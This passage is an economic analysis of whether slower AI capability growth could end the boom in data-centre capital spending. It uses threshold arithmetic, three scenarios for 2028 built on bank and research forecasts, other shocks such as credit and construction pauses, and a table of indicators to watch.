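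Forecasts have missed by much more than that. Companies' spending plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to a commentary by asset manager AllianceBernstein on Advisor Perspectives. Four companies already plan to spend more in 2026 than UBS's July total for that year. AllianceBernstein expects physical limits to slow and prolong the boom, and expects the five largest builders to spend nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030.

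None of the forecasters gives slower capability growth as a reason for the slowdown. Redwood's argument comes closest, since disappointing models would bring in less revenue. But revenue could also fall short if models kept improving and customers were slow to use them.

### A test from the growth of computing power

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Yet spending is on course to be more than five times as high in 2026 as in 2023. It should have fallen if any slowdown were enough to cut investment, as Clark once thought.

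The threshold formula gets this right. At 25% wear and constant prices, purchases can't fall if growth is above 75%, and growing 2.5-fold means growing by 150%. The test was easy, though, because growth never came close to the threshold. The result counts against the crude version of the accelerator, but it can't show how builders would react if growth fell to 20%.

Epoch AI's figure measures sales of computing power, so it only approximates growth in the stock. It is also a poor guide to total capital spending when AI chips are a small part of the budget. In 2023, the computing power sold grew sixfold while the five companies' capital spending fell by 3%.

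Comparing the figure with spending gives an estimate of how prices are changing. In 2025 spending rose by 69% and computing power sold by about 150%, so the price of computing fell by about a third. In 2026 spending will roughly double, which implies a price fall of about a sixth. Dollar spending stops growing when growth in computing power sold drops to about 20% if prices keep falling at the 2026 rate, or to about 48% if they fall at the 2025 rate. These estimates are rough because the spending includes buildings and Epoch AI counts chips bought by other companies.

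The years since 2023 also provide little evidence about the effects of slower capability growth, because capability growth hasn't slowed. METR's time horizons grew faster while growth in computing power was slowing. This suggests that AI can keep progressing when computing power grows more slowly, but it doesn't show whether AI spending would continue if progress slowed.

### Three cases for 2028

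The earlier split of computing demand connects these figures to capability, counting cheaper chips as part of the efficiency gain. Suppose that in 2027 use triples, computing per task doubles and efficiency rises fourfold. Desired capital is then multiplied by 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5, a 50% increase, which is close to the 51% in the first table. The three numbers are guesses, and other combinations would give the same growth.

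**Capability slows but adoption continues.** The number of tasks worth giving to AI doubles in 2028 instead of tripling, and customers again take up a third of those they haven't yet tried, so use grows 2.2-fold. The same slowdown in research reduces the efficiency gain from fourfold to 3.2-fold, and computing per task still doubles. Desired capital grows by 39%, and spending rises by 27% to $1,380 billion.

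This result depends heavily on how much efficiency improves. If it still improves fourfold, desired capital grows by only 11% and spending falls by 28%, even though adoption continues. Spending rises only if the efficiency gain slows to about 3.5-fold or less.

Slower efficiency gains also mean smaller price cuts. If use rises by 0.5% for every 1% fall in price, desired capital grows by 24% with the 3.2-fold gain, just below the threshold, and spending falls by 2%. A moderate slowdown in capability growth could therefore end the growth in spending without causing a slump.

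Suppliers can still suffer while spending rises. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, estimated that the region would grow by 2.5% in 2027 if growth in AI investment fell back to its 2024 rate. That would be the region's weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997, apart from the pandemic (高, 2026, *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*).

**Capability and adoption both slow.** Customers adopt AI for only a fifth of the remaining tasks, perhaps because new models disappoint them or the remaining work is harder to reorganise. Use grows 1.7-fold. With the same 3.2-fold efficiency gain, desired capital grows by 8% and spending falls by 34% to $720 billion.

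The result also depends on whether companies have the capacity they want at the end of 2027. If they are 10% short, they keep ordering to catch up, and spending falls by only 12%. If they have overbuilt by 10%, spending falls by 53%.

The multiplier would deepen this slump in 2029. Suppose suppliers spend 10 cents of each dollar of investment with their customers, and each dollar of annual demand needs $3 of equipment. The $370 billion drop in spending would then cut investment by about another $110 billion the following year. Lenders might also react. Masoni notes that the Bank for International Settlements warned in June that disappointing returns could abruptly reduce financing and turn the boom into a long bust.

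Slower capability growth could cause all of this if it makes customers hesitate. But customers could also hesitate because of legal worries, tight budgets or a lack of trained staff, so a forecaster needs evidence about their reasons before attributing their hesitation to slower capability growth.

**Capability keeps growing but credit tightens.** Suppose desired capital grows by another 50% in 2028, so that the five companies want to spend $1,620 billion. Morgan Stanley expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to generate $1,230 billion in cash from operations that year. If they pay a tenth of it to shareholders and cannot borrow, they have $1,107 billion to invest, 12% more than the $985 billion Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend in 2027. If Oracle has to halve its spending to about $50 billion, the five together spend about $1,160 billion, 6% more than in 2027.

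On these figures, a complete stop in lending would cancel over $450 billion of investment that companies want to make, but the largest builders' total spending would not fall. It would fall only if their cash also came in well below the forecast, which assumes that AI revenue keeps growing. The smaller companies have much less protection. In Morgan Stanley's test of heavier borrowing, the ratio of earnings to interest falls from about 31 to 12 at the four largest companies, and from 4 to 1.8 at Oracle and SpaceX.

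A larger boom would be more fragile. If the four companies' spending in 2027 matched Morgan Stanley's figure of $1,470 billion, having only $1,107 billion of cash would force them to cut it by 25%, though leases could cover part of the gap. JPMorgan expects much of the money raised in 2027 to pay for building in 2028, so if the bond market closed next autumn, that might not affect total spending until the year after.

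### Shocks that could look the same

In July 2026, New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centres, with a one-year pause, and the governor-elect of Texas wants a pause too, according to a headline in EconoTimes. The research firm Empirical estimates that about 70% of American projects face some local opposition. If more states halt construction, spending could fall while customers are still waiting for capacity.

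Delays can also move spending between years. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to add 32 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027 and 39 gigawatts in 2028, a rise of 21% (钛媒体, *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*). The bank thinks that about five gigawatts of American capacity may open a year late (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026). Removing all five from the 2028 figure would reduce the rise to 6%.

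Power shortages may take longer to show up in chip sales. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of the 97 they need through 2028, but companies can keep buying scarce chips before they have the power to run them. When they stop, chip orders could fall suddenly because of a shortage that began much earlier.

A court order or a safety pause is harder to tell apart from slower capability growth, because either could cause that slowdown. A court could forbid developers to train larger models, or a government could halt training until developers show they can control the results. Suppose training uses a third of the computing stock and that third stops growing, while the computing customers need for inference grows by 40%. The whole stock then grows by 27%, barely above the threshold. If spending then fell, the order or pause would have started the downturn.

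The AI boom can help cause higher interest rates, so they aren't always an outside shock. Economists at Bank of America warn that continued double-digit growth in AI spending could push up wages and inflation (金融界, *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓*, 2026). If a central bank raised rates in response, that would squeeze the boom.

### Indicators to watch

These calculations suggest that slower capability growth alone would probably slow or stop the rise in spending in 2028. Spending would fall by a quarter or more only if there were also slower adoption, excess capacity, or efficiency gains that continued after capability growth weakened. The readings below would change that judgement.

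| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Reading that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's time horizons | 3.6 months | More than a year in two successive updates. Capability has clearly slowed, so use the slowdown cases. |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falls 13-fold a year | Still falls this fast after time horizons stall. Expect spending to fall even if adoption continues. |
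| Cloud sales to customers outside the AI industry | Not published separately; total sales grew 39% at AWS and 48% at Azure | Growth below 25% for two quarters while capacity is available. An accelerator downturn becomes likely. |
| Waiting time for rented chips | Customers still waiting | No wait, and rents fall faster than the cost of new computing. Companies have overbuilt. |
| Investors' bids for hyperscaler bonds | Under twice the amount on offer in July, nearly five times in February | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta cancels a sale for lack of buyers. Use the credit case. |
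| Planned chip-packaging capacity for 2028 | 50% above 2027 | Chip makers cancel most of the expansion. Expect chip orders to weaken next. |

The 25% reading for cloud sales assumes that each dollar of sales still requires the same amount of equipment. Weak sales while customers are still queuing would suggest a shortage of capacity.

Small movements in bond prices mean little. JPMorgan found that some hyperscalers' borrowing costs rose by about 0.15 percentage points relative to government bonds after the market absorbed an extra $75 billion of debt in June and July, then partly fell back (金融界, *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元*, 2026). The bank thought investors were worried more about the amount of new debt than about whether the companies could repay it. Oracle's borrowing costs approached those of junk bonds after a rating cut, but this is a warning about Oracle and similar borrowers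 more than about the whole industry.

Packaging plants, which join processors and memory into one unit, have to expand before chip sales can grow, so their plans show what suppliers expect. Morgan Stanley's Asian team forecasts that capacity will rise from 250,000 wafers a month in 2027 to 374,000 in 2028. Cutting that growth to, say, 20% would hurt the makers of packaging tools badly, but chip sales could still rise.

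The companies' own plans for 2028 will be the most direct evidence, and some may arrive before the end of 2027. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and Tencent is weighing how much it will get for its AI spending in 2028, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026). If the large American builders announce totals below their 2027 spending after sales slow, with METR's measure already weakening and bonds still selling easily, that would be the best evidence yet that slower capability growth can start a downturn.
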